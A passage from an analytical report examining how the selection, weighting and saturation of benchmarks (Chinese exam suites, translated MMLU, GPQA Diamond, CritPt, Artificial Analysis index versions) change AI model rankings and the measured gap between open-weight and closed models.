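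| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 38.1 | 75.0 | 62.75 | 61.87 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Adding the Chinese test, one of fifteen, cuts second-place GPT-5.4's lead over third-place DeepSeek by five sixths, from 0.66 points to 0.11.

A developer's country does not reliably predict its model's score on this test. Google's model scores highest, and the Chinese models Kimi and GLM score slightly below both GPT-5.4 and Claude. Even so, including the test helps all three Chinese models against GPT-5.4, because adding a test to an unweighted mean helps a model against a rival whenever it does better relative to that rival on the new test than on the others on average. Kimi trails GPT-5.4 by an average of 4.9 points on the other fourteen tests but by only 0.9 on this one, so including it narrows the gap between their averages.

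Part of DeepSeek's gain on GPT-5.4 also has little to do with Chinese. DeepSeek is 7.6 points ahead on the Chinese questions but 12.6 ahead on the English ones. Dropping the English test would widen GPT-5.4's lead to 1.01 points, more than dropping the Chinese test does. DeepSeek seems to be better at recalling facts in either language, and including both tests counts that skill twice in the average.

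*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) still includes the exam suite C-Eval in its comparison of three DeepSeek base models, which score 92.1, 93.1 and 92.1. Gaps this small can hardly affect the order of those three, though the test could still matter in a comparison with a model trained on little Chinese.

Developers in other countries also include tests in their own languages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the Korean model A.X K2 with open-weight rivals such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Nvidia's Nemotron in six categories of tests, one of which is Korean. It reports that the model is strongest in mathematics and Korean, and explains that it tests Korean because other evaluations neglect the language. In an equally weighted average of the six categories, Korean would count for a sixth of the score, as much as all the coding tests together.

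### An index that leaves other languages out

By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's composite index as "a primarily text-based, English-language evaluation suite". The index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company also tests models in other languages, using tests such as a short version of the translated Global MMLU, but publishes those results separately and doesn't count them in the index.

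Every language-specific suite has a weight of zero in the lead formula. Improving a model's Chinese, Hindi or Arabic therefore raises its index score only if the work also improves its English results.

DeepSeek's 2024 table gives an idea of how much such a rule can matter. Limiting the table to English, code and English-language mathematics removes two multilingual tests and the eight that are wholly or partly Chinese. Llama's lead over Qwen then grows to 1.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama shrinks from 5.3 points on all 31 tests to 3.3. The models are old and the tests differ from those in the index, so these figures don't show how far any current model would move.

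Artificial Analysis states the language scope of its Intelligence Index on the methodology page, but the name doesn't indicate it, and people who quote the number seldom quote the methodology. The company also calls the index a more useful way to compare language models than any other metric in existence. That may be true for a buyer who works in English, but the index doesn't show which model writes better Chinese.

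### Translated tests

Giving every model the same questions in Chinese, Hindi and Spanish can still favour the country where the questions were written, because translation doesn't change their subject matter. Huang and colleagues argued that even a flawless translation of an English test would fail to show whether a model knows the history, culture and laws that matter to Chinese users.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of this there is in MMLU. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its judges thought that answering it took knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. By that standard 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. (Every subject had the same number of questions in the sample,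 which isn't so in MMLU itself, so the share in the full test may be a little different.)

Most of these questions concern the West. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels and East Asian culture for 3.1%. Among the questions that need regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Culturally sensitive questions made up 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science and mathematics.

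The researchers then built a version of MMLU in 42 languages, using human translations where they could and machine translation elsewhere, and ran 14 models on it. For each language, they ranked the models on the whole annotated sample, on its culturally sensitive part and on its neutral part. On average, 3.4 models per language ranked differently on the neutral part than on the whole sample, by a total of 3.7 places, and 5.7 models ranked differently on the sensitive part, by a total of 7.3 places. Chinese and Hindi were among the languages whose rankings changed most.

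Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural content distorts rankings on translated tests, but their comparison exaggerates how much of the movement in rankings is due to culture. The neutral part makes up 72% of the full sample it is measured against, so its ranking could hardly differ much from the full sample's. The sensitive part has only 792 questions, which makes its scores noisier. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is about 1.6 points on the sensitive part and 1.0 on the neutral part. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive part and 10% of the neutral part, so a model that is good at the humanities would rise on the sensitive questions whatever culture they came from. The lead researchers also worked at Cohere, whose own Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise on the sensitive part in several languages, including Chinese.

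A translated MMLU largely tests whether a model can answer questions about American and European matters in another language. DeepSeek's 2024 table includes such a test, a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages that OpenAI commissioned. Qwen beat Llama on it by 1.0 point, compared with 16.7 points on C-Eval. Chinese is only one of the 14 languages, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the pattern in the Chinese tests, where Llama could handle the language but lacked the local knowledge. Whoever compiles a table can therefore make Llama look nearly equal to Qwen or far behind it by filling the "multilingual" column with a translated test or one originally written in the language.

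### Whether such tests belong in a general average

The best reason to include Chinese tests is that many people use these models in Chinese. DeepSeek describes Chinese writing as one of the main uses of its models and evaluates it separately from the standard benchmarks. On everyday writing requests, its V4-Pro won 62.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1%. On 30 professional tasks in Chinese, human judges who didn't know which model was which found it at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. But on the most demanding writing prompts, it won only 45.9% of comparisons with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and lost 52.0%. DeepSeek ran these tests on its own product, but they cover what a Chinese customer would want to know about, and no English benchmark does.

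Leaving out Chinese-language tests doesn't make an average neutral. MMLU has been a standard "general" benchmark for years, yet nearly three quarters of its questions on Western culture require knowledge of the United States. The objection that Chinese driving rules have nothing to do with intelligence also applies to American accounting rules.

Readers usually assume that an "overall" score applies to their own use. An English-speaking engineer who chose Qwen over Llama in 2024 because of its higher mean on DeepSeek's table would have been relying on tests of Chinese exams and poetry. A mix of English and Chinese also doesn't represent the world's languages. Chinese had six tests to itself in that table and a share of several others, while Hindi, Arabic and Spanish were covered only by the two multilingual tests, to whatever extent those included them. The mix reflects DeepSeek's training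 text, which the company describes in the report as mostly English and Chinese. Matching the tests to the training text is sensible when checking one's own model, but it is a rather arbitrary basis for ranking other models.

Double counting is harder to defend, and it happens easily with Chinese exam suites. *M3KE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023), for example, contains 20,477 questions in 71 tasks from every level of the Chinese education system and covers much of the same ground as C-Eval and CMMLU. In DeepSeek's 2024 table, no model's scores on C-Eval and CMMLU differ by more than 2.6 points, so the second test adds little information but gives Chinese exam questions more weight in the average. The two tests account for 32.5 points of Qwen's 35.3-point total lead over Llama, and treating them as one test cuts Qwen's lead in the mean from 1.14 to 0.64.

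English tests overlap too. The same table has three versions of MMLU and two levels each of the RACE reading test and the ARC science test. Merging the near-duplicates in both languages, including two closely related coding tests, would put Qwen 0.8 points ahead. Merging only the Chinese ones would bias the average in the other direction.

When two models have close averages, one extra test can change which is ahead. Suppose DeepSeek had added a second Chinese test of factual knowledge to its 2026 table, and its model had led GPT-5.4 by the same 7.6 points as on the first. Its model's average would have gone from 0.1 points below GPT-5.4's to 0.4 points above, although the second test would have given readers almost no new information.

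Singh and colleagues recommend publishing results on culturally sensitive and neutral questions separately, and the same approach works for languages. If a table gives separate means for Chinese tests and all others, readers can choose their own weights. In the 2024 table, Qwen leads Llama by 7.6 points on the eight tests that are wholly or partly Chinese, and Llama leads by 1.1 on the other 23. The two models tie when the Chinese tests have about 13% of the weight, so a company that did a tenth of its work in Chinese would have been better off with Llama, and one that did a fifth with Qwen. DeepSeek's list gives the Chinese tests 26% of the weight, and an English-only index gives them none.

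## GPQA Diamond and the effect of saturated tests on an average

A test that strongly favours one model can change an average, as the Chinese exam suites did. Tests on which the leading models tie also affect it, though less visibly. By the autumn of 2026, the leading models were tying on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

### The test and its best scores

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs got 65% right on GPQA, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34%. Random guessing among the four options would get about 25%. The Diamond set keeps only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right.

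The highest score Artificial Analysis measured was 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about seven questions wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 95.45% in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from Vals AI, another testing firm. The fifth-placed model there scored 93.94%, which is three fewer correct answers than Gemini, and the seventeenth had only six fewer.

GPQA Diamond scores don't depend much on who runs the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores and those that developers reported for their top models. But the top scores are so close together that even a small difference can change the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% with Artificial Analysis and 94.4% with Vals AI, a difference of 0.9 points, which is more than half the gap between first and fifth place.

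A model that gets 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such models has one of about 2.2. By the usual 95% test of significance, the first model on the Vals AI table that is clearly worse than the leader is in 25th place. (This treats the two models' mistakes as independent. They answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could probably detect somewhat smaller differences.)

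Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index on 4 September 2026, calling the test "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models.

GPQA Diamond still separates weaker models well. Scores on the Vals AI table go down to 27%, and many small or older models are in the 60s and 70s. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation problems, that saturation depends on which models are compared and how, so no fixed score marks the point where it begins. The test can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between two leading models and still add twenty points to the gap between one of them and a small model.

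### What tied tests do under each rule

Tests that no longer separate the models dilute a lead in the average, as the school-knowledge test does in the invented table. If model A leads model B by 10 points on each of four tests, adding six tests on which they tie reduces A's lead in the plain mean from 10 points to 4 (40 points divided by ten tests). In a weighted mean, the lead shrinks by the tied tests' share of the total weight.

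When two models score exactly the same on a test, including it in a plain mean doesn't change which model ranks higher, but it does shrink the gap between their averages. A developer whose model is behind can therefore truthfully report a smaller gap by adding a few old, saturated tests. A developer whose model is ahead has an incentive to leave those tests out, and can justify this by calling them obsolete.

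The smaller figure can be the better guide for some buyers. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, note that saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. If both models do equally well on six tenths of a buyer's work, a 4-point lead describes the buyer's situation better than a 10-point one. A compiler who drops every saturated test measures the difference on hard tasks only, which is useful to know but may matter little to a buyer whose tasks are easy.

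Scores on a saturated test also differ a little by luck. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 95% on six tests the size of GPQA Diamond. In an average of ten tests, luck on those six would move the gap between the models by about 0.5 points (one standard deviation). That is very unlikely to reverse a 4-point lead. But if A had led by only 1 point on the four live tests, its lead in the average would be 0.4 points, and B would come out ahead about 23% of the time because of luck on the saturated tests.

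A win rate, which ignores margins, is much more sensitive to luck. Suppose A beats B on two of three live tests, and a compiler adds four tests on which the models are equally good. If each of the four is a coin flip, A needs to win at least two of them to stay ahead. It wins none or only one in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so A falls behind 31% of the time. Adding more tied tests makes the result still more random:

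| Tied tests added | A's lead in the plain mean, from 10 points on four live tests | Chance that A falls behind in the win rate, from two wins on three live tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 25% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 31% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 34% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 38% |

Counting any difference within the margin of error as half a win for each model can avoid most of this problem. With four tied tests, A would have four wins out of seven (57%), compared with 67% on the live tests alone. The tied tests would still dilute A's lead, as they do in a plain mean, but would no longer reverse it.

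Luck can have an even larger effect when the table has many models. On the Vals AI table, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model share sixteenth place with 92.42%. Two more correct answers would raise Claude's score by one point and tie it with the three models in seventh place. Its win rate on this test among the top seventeen models would rise from 3% to 53%.

A standardised mean has a similar weakness if the compiler calculates the spread from the leading models alone. The standard deviation of Vals AI's top five scores is 0.60 points, so a lead of three questions puts the first model 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the fifth. On an unsaturated test where the same five models had a standard deviation of 8 points, a model would need a 20-point lead to gain as much. In this case, standardising the scores to put tests on an equal footing gives a lot of influence to differences that are mostly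 noise.

Calculating the spread from a wide range of models largely solves this problem. Scores across all the models on the Vals AI table range from 27% to 95%, so the spread is many times larger and a difference of three questions has little effect on the standardised score. A saturated test then shrinks a model's lead in the average instead of magnifying noise. Anyone who publishes a standardised mean should therefore say which models they used to calculate the spread, because adding or removing weak models changes how much each test counts.

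### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks to find out how many have this problem. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The sample therefore represents well-known tests better than benchmarks in general.

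One definition of saturation is "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated when its best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not yet near that level, the benchmark is called stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score higher.

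Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so R is the gap in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical (R = 0) and falls towards 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.9 or more "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything less "very low".

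The exponent α controls how much the number of questions, n, affects the standard error. In the ordinary formula, α is 1. Akhtar and colleagues use 0.5, which replaces n with its square root, so 198 questions count as about 14. They chose this value because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With α at 1, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that they would almost never appear saturated.

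With this setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, the researchers found no significant association between saturation and either a benchmark's citations or its number of appearances in developers' reports.

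Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Artificial Analysis has been increasing the share of private tests in its index and says this is to prevent gaming. A private test can still do that even if the best models eventually all do well on it.

The 44 English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than the 16 multilingual ones. But the multilingual benchmarks were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 for the English ones, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference in saturation to age. Adding tests in other languages may therefore give a comparison some unsaturated tests for a while, but they may not stay that way longer than English ones.

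Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers. Larger test sets were also less saturated, which the paper treats as one of its main findings, but the formula itself produces part of that result. With a best score of 94% and a fifth-best of 91%, the index is 0.91 for a test of 198 questions and 0.49 for one of 12,000. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the association between size and saturation is little evidence of how fast models' scores converge on them.

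### How far the index depends on one setting

For the same two scores on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, the index depends heavily on α. The products s(1 − s) are 0.0564 and 0.0819, which add up to 0.1383. Dividing by √198, or 14.07, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.099. The 3-point gap is then 0.30 standard errors, and the index is 0.91, or "very high". If every question counts fully, the standard error falls to 0.026, the gap becomes 1.14 standard errors, and the index is 0.28, or "low".

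Real scores also move between categories:

| Test | Best and fifth-best scores | Index at α = 0.5 | Index at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Vals AI, September 2026 | 95.45, 93.94 | 0.97 (very high) | 0.64 (moderate) |
| GPQA Diamond, scores in Akhtar and colleagues | 87.7, 82.9 | 0.88 (high) | 0.16 (low) |
| MATH-500, scores in Akhtar and colleagues | 99.2, 98.2 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |

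MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. (Akhtar and colleagues list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions. The table uses the correct 198. With 564, the index at their default setting would be 0.80, which is still "high".)

Akhtar and colleagues checked how their results changed with other settings:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default index | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
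|---|---|---|
| Best three models instead of best five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0, which ignores the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1, which counts every question fully | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The paper concludes that the signal is stable, because the order of the benchmarks hardly changes and most of the moves are between neighbouring categories. That is a fair defence of the order. But the finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated depends on the categories, and at α = 1 only 11 benchmarks keep theirs. It would be safer to claim only that some well-known benchmarks are clearly more saturated than others, not that nearly half of the 60 are saturated.

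The category names can also mislead when every question counts. The boundary between "low" and "moderate" saturation is a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, but the usual 95% test requires 1.96, so a benchmark can have "low" saturation even when its best and fifth-best models are statistically indistinguishable. This is true of the 94% and 91% example, the MATH-500 scores and the older GPQA Diamond scores. The gap in the Vals AI scores is even smaller, at about 0.7 standard errors. So α affects GPQA Diamond's category but not the case for treating it as saturated among the leading models.

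The default setting has the opposite problem on large tests, where it can make a real lead look like chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the best model was 11.4 points ahead of the fifth-best. The index counts the 2,500 questions as 50, which makes this lead 1.2 standard errors. Counting them all makes it 8.7 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

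The index also doesn't test the second half of the definition, that scores are near the highest attainable level. It uses the best score so far as its estimate of that level, so the leading model always meets the condition. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this reflects stagnation. GPQA Diamond had an index of 0.88 when its best score was 87.7%, and models have since gained more than eight points. A high index indicates that a test does not separate the current leading models, but those models may still have plenty of room to improve.

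### Removing the questions that the best models always solve

Someone compiling an average can drop a saturated test's easiest questions instead of the whole test. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt, a test of research-level physics. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions created CritPt's problems, modelling them on small original research projects.

The revised version, CritPt v2, has 70 problems. Before adding it to the index in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. Only the remaining 40, a fixed, private "hard subset", count towards the index.

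All seven models had full marks on the removed problems, so those problems didn't affect the differences between their scores. Removing them leaves each gap in solved problems unchanged, but the gap is now divided by 40 instead of 70. Every percentage gap among the seven is therefore 70/40, or 1.75, times as large as on the full test. This reverses dilution and can't change the order of the seven on this test.

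Using the hard subset can change the models' order in an average, because larger gaps on one test count for more against the gaps on the others. CritPt v2 has 10% of the weight in the index. For the seven models, using the hard subset has the same effect on their leads as raising the full test's weight to 17.5% while leaving the other tests' weights unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the hard subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both were among the seven, their scores on all 70 problems would be about 84% and 78%, and the gap would be 6.3 points instead of 11. The removal would then have moved the index by about half a point in Astra's favour. Opus 5.5 led the index by 58 to 57, so half a point is a noticeable part of its lead.

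The factor of 1.75 doesn't apply to models outside the seven, which may have failed some of the removed problems. Suppose another model also scores 61% on the hard subset but solves only 21 of the 30 easier problems. It would be about 13 points behind a model that solves all 30 on the full test, but level with it on the hard subset. A much weaker model that solves six of the easier problems and none of the hard ones would be 69 points behind that same model on the full test and 61 points behind on the hard subset. Removing the easier problems therefore widens the gaps among the strongest models and can narrow the gap between them and the rest.

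Selecting problems by the models' own results also makes the scores depend slightly on luck. A problem stayed in the subset if any of the seven models failed it at least once in their 35 combined attempts. Suppose each model has a 98% chance of solving a certain problem. That problem has about a 51% chance of staying in, and if it does, the seven models' average success rate on it will be about 96%, because at least one attempt must have failed. A later model of equal ability would average 98%. If Artificial Analysis kept the original attempts as the seven models' scores, those models would be at a small disadvantage to later ones, probably a fraction of a point on the whole subset.

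The hard subset is not cherry-picked. The rule required all seven models to solve a problem every time, so it did not single out any model for an advantage. It also makes sense for an index meant to separate the leading models. But the selection is less neutral than GPQA Diamond's, which was based on how people had answered the questions and did not use results from the models the test would later rank.

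Filtering questions doesn't always have much effect. Artificial Analysis also removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and at the same time removed public questions, added new ones and corrected errors. Models then scored an average of 2 points lower on the test's own scale, with a median drop of 0.6. Because the changes were made together, those figures don't isolate the effect of removing saturated questions. For CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 problems and lists the full test as a separate evaluation, so readers can compare the gap between two models on the full test with the gap on the hard subset.

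## The gap between open-weight and closed models, measured with different sets of tests

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends largely on the choice of tests. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points behind on version 5. Other researchers measure the gap in months, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight.

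### Three revisions in eight weeks

Artificial Analysis revised its index three times between 4 September and 27 October 2026. An update in June had already given more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Version 4.2 dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added two tests of office work. AA-Briefcase consists of long projects with thousands of source files, and GDP.pdf asks questions about professional documents. Artificial Analysis said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major releases, but that the best models were now improving too quickly to wait for version 5. It also raised the weight of held-out tests, whose questions or answers developers can't see, from 20% to 40%.

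Version 4.3 followed later in September. Artificial Analysis switched to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which a model works by typing commands into a computer. It also replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private business tasks run with the software company Zapier.

Version 5 changed much more:

| Test | Weight in version 4.3 | Weight in version 5 | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
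| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | – | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No |
| SciCode | 10% | – | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in version 5) | 10% | 10% | No |
| CritPt (hard subset in version 5) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
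| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AA-LCR | 5% | – | No |

Two new tests made up 30% of the weight. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects, and a model gets credit only if the project's maintainer would accept its change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks. Existing tests whose questions Artificial Analysis had revised or filtered made up another 35%, and unchanged tests made up the remaining 35%. The share of held-out tests rose from 45% to 60%, entirely because of FrontierCode.

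The company gives three good reasons for these changes, none of which is about open-weight models: the index should resemble real work, resist gaming and avoid saturated tests.

### The same two models on both versions

The 3-point and 12-point gaps are both between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists Kimi at 55 on version 4.3.2, a minor update, and *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) reported 58 for Opus 5.5 on 24 October. Three days later, on version 5, Opus 5.5 again scored 58 and Kimi scored 46.

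Earlier gaps on the index involve other models. Artificial Analysis published the April scores below in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the July scores in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the September scores when it launched version 4.3.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | 60 | 54 (Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro) | 6 |
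| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | 53 | 44 (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3) | 9 |
| 24 October | 4.3.2 | 58 | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | 58 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 12 |

Version 4.3 therefore showed a 9-point gap when it came out, and Moonshot's new model cut it to 3 points within weeks. Only the last step, from 3 to 12 points, is due entirely to the change of version.

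Both October figures treat Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights and had only promised to do so on 4 November. The best model that anyone could download on 27 October scored 32 on version 5, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

A change of scale alone can't explain the wider gap, because stretching or shifting a scale keeps the models in the same order, and here the order changed. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the old version. On version 5, Astra is 11 points ahead.

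Some stretching did happen. GLM-5.3, an older open-weight model, went from about 14 points behind Opus 5.5 to 26 behind, so its gap grew by a factor of 1.9. The same factor would turn Kimi's 3 points into between 5 and 6. (This is a rough yardstick, since GLM's old score dates from September and all the scores are rounded.)

Most of the rest comes from the new tests. Artificial Analysis published enough individual scores to show where the 12 points come from:

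| Test in version 5 | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to Opus 5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | less than 1 |

Kimi scored at most 28% on FrontierCode, because that was the score of the best open-weight model there, one of DeepSeek's. The two new tests therefore account for at least 6.4 of the 12 points. They weren't part of the old 3-point gap, so they also account for at least 6.4 of the 9 points by which the gap grew. The removals, the revised questions and the lower weight of GDP.pdf together account for the rest, which is at most 2.6 points. Rounding could move the total by a point or two in either direction.

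Without the two new tests, and with their weight shared among the other seven, Opus 5.5 would still lead by up to 8 points. The order of the two models doesn't change, but the size of the lead depends largely on how much weight whoever compiles the average gives to scientific research and to code that a maintainer would accept.

Private test questions explain less of the lead than one might expect. The two widest gaps in the table are on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, and neither counts towards the 60% of the weight that is held out. Together they add 6.9 points to the lead, while the two held-out tests in the table add at least 4.3. An open-weight model can also do well on private questions. When version 4.3 came out, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on AutomationBench-AA, compared with 68.5% for the leader, GPT-6 Astra. However, a new public test resembles a private one for a while, because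 developers have had little time to practise on it.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same model scored only 39.9% on version 4.0, so the new version is much harder. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score on version 4.0, at 67%. Harder tests leave room for a gap, but it can favor either side, depending on what the models are good at.

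The September revisions had also hurt open-weight models. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best of them was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on version 4.1.1. On version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50 and the two best open-weight models each scored 44, so the gap had tripled to six points without a new model from either side.

### The cost to comparisons over time

An index that keeps its old tests eventually stops separating the best models, so it has to be revised. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using a single set for all models in history is a mistake. Choosing new tests is hard, however. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than testers have of how to create meaningful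 tests of the best models.

Scores from before and after a revision of the tests are not comparable. Kimi K3's successor scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on the same version of the tests, but its score of 46 in October looks like a large decline from Kimi K3's 57 in July. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 51 in September (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*).

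The gap in points between two models is less sensitive to a change of tests than a single score is, because part of the change cancels out. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 59 to 47 and Kimi K3 from 57 to 44, so Sol's lead only grew from two points to three. But the changes don't reliably cancel out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop on version 5 shows, and a reader who sees only the gap can't tell when they haven't.

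Artificial Analysis launched a second index on the same day as version 5 to deal with this. The Progress Index tracks models over time on one continuous scale, so the Intelligence Index can keep changing its tests. The drawback is that the company now has two rankings that may disagree.

### Gaps measured in months

Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of units. The lag is usually the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

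The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, and it would have grown as much even if closed models had not improved. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) treats 93 days as the time Kimi needed to catch up, which overstates that time by almost half.

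Raschka also calculated the lag at release for other models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Progress hasn't been steady, and the lag depends heavily on which release is considered.

Epoch AI avoids that by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its composite index and found when closed models had reached that level. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

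The four-month average lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. Each score is uncertain by several points, so Kimi may count as level with Gemini under the lenient rule. When Epoch AI used the same models and tests but required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

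Mozilla reached a similar figure with a different method. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In Mozilla's analysis of METR's data, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, so open-weight models lagged by 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months.

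Mozilla, which advocates open AI, makes the headline claim that open models have caught up on capability and price, but it also reports figures that weaken this claim. Kimi K3 came first on a ranking of website code judged by developers, but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, among other tests, in version 5 of its index, so not every change to the index disadvantaged open-weight models.

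Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reach the most optimistic conclusion. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. They find that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. This trend rests on three catch-up times, and the tests reflect what the researchers call a combination of personal taste and popularity. The trend also doesn't measure the gap to the current leader, which can stay just as far ahead even as open-weight models match each era's first closed model sooner.

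### Held-out tests and government evaluations

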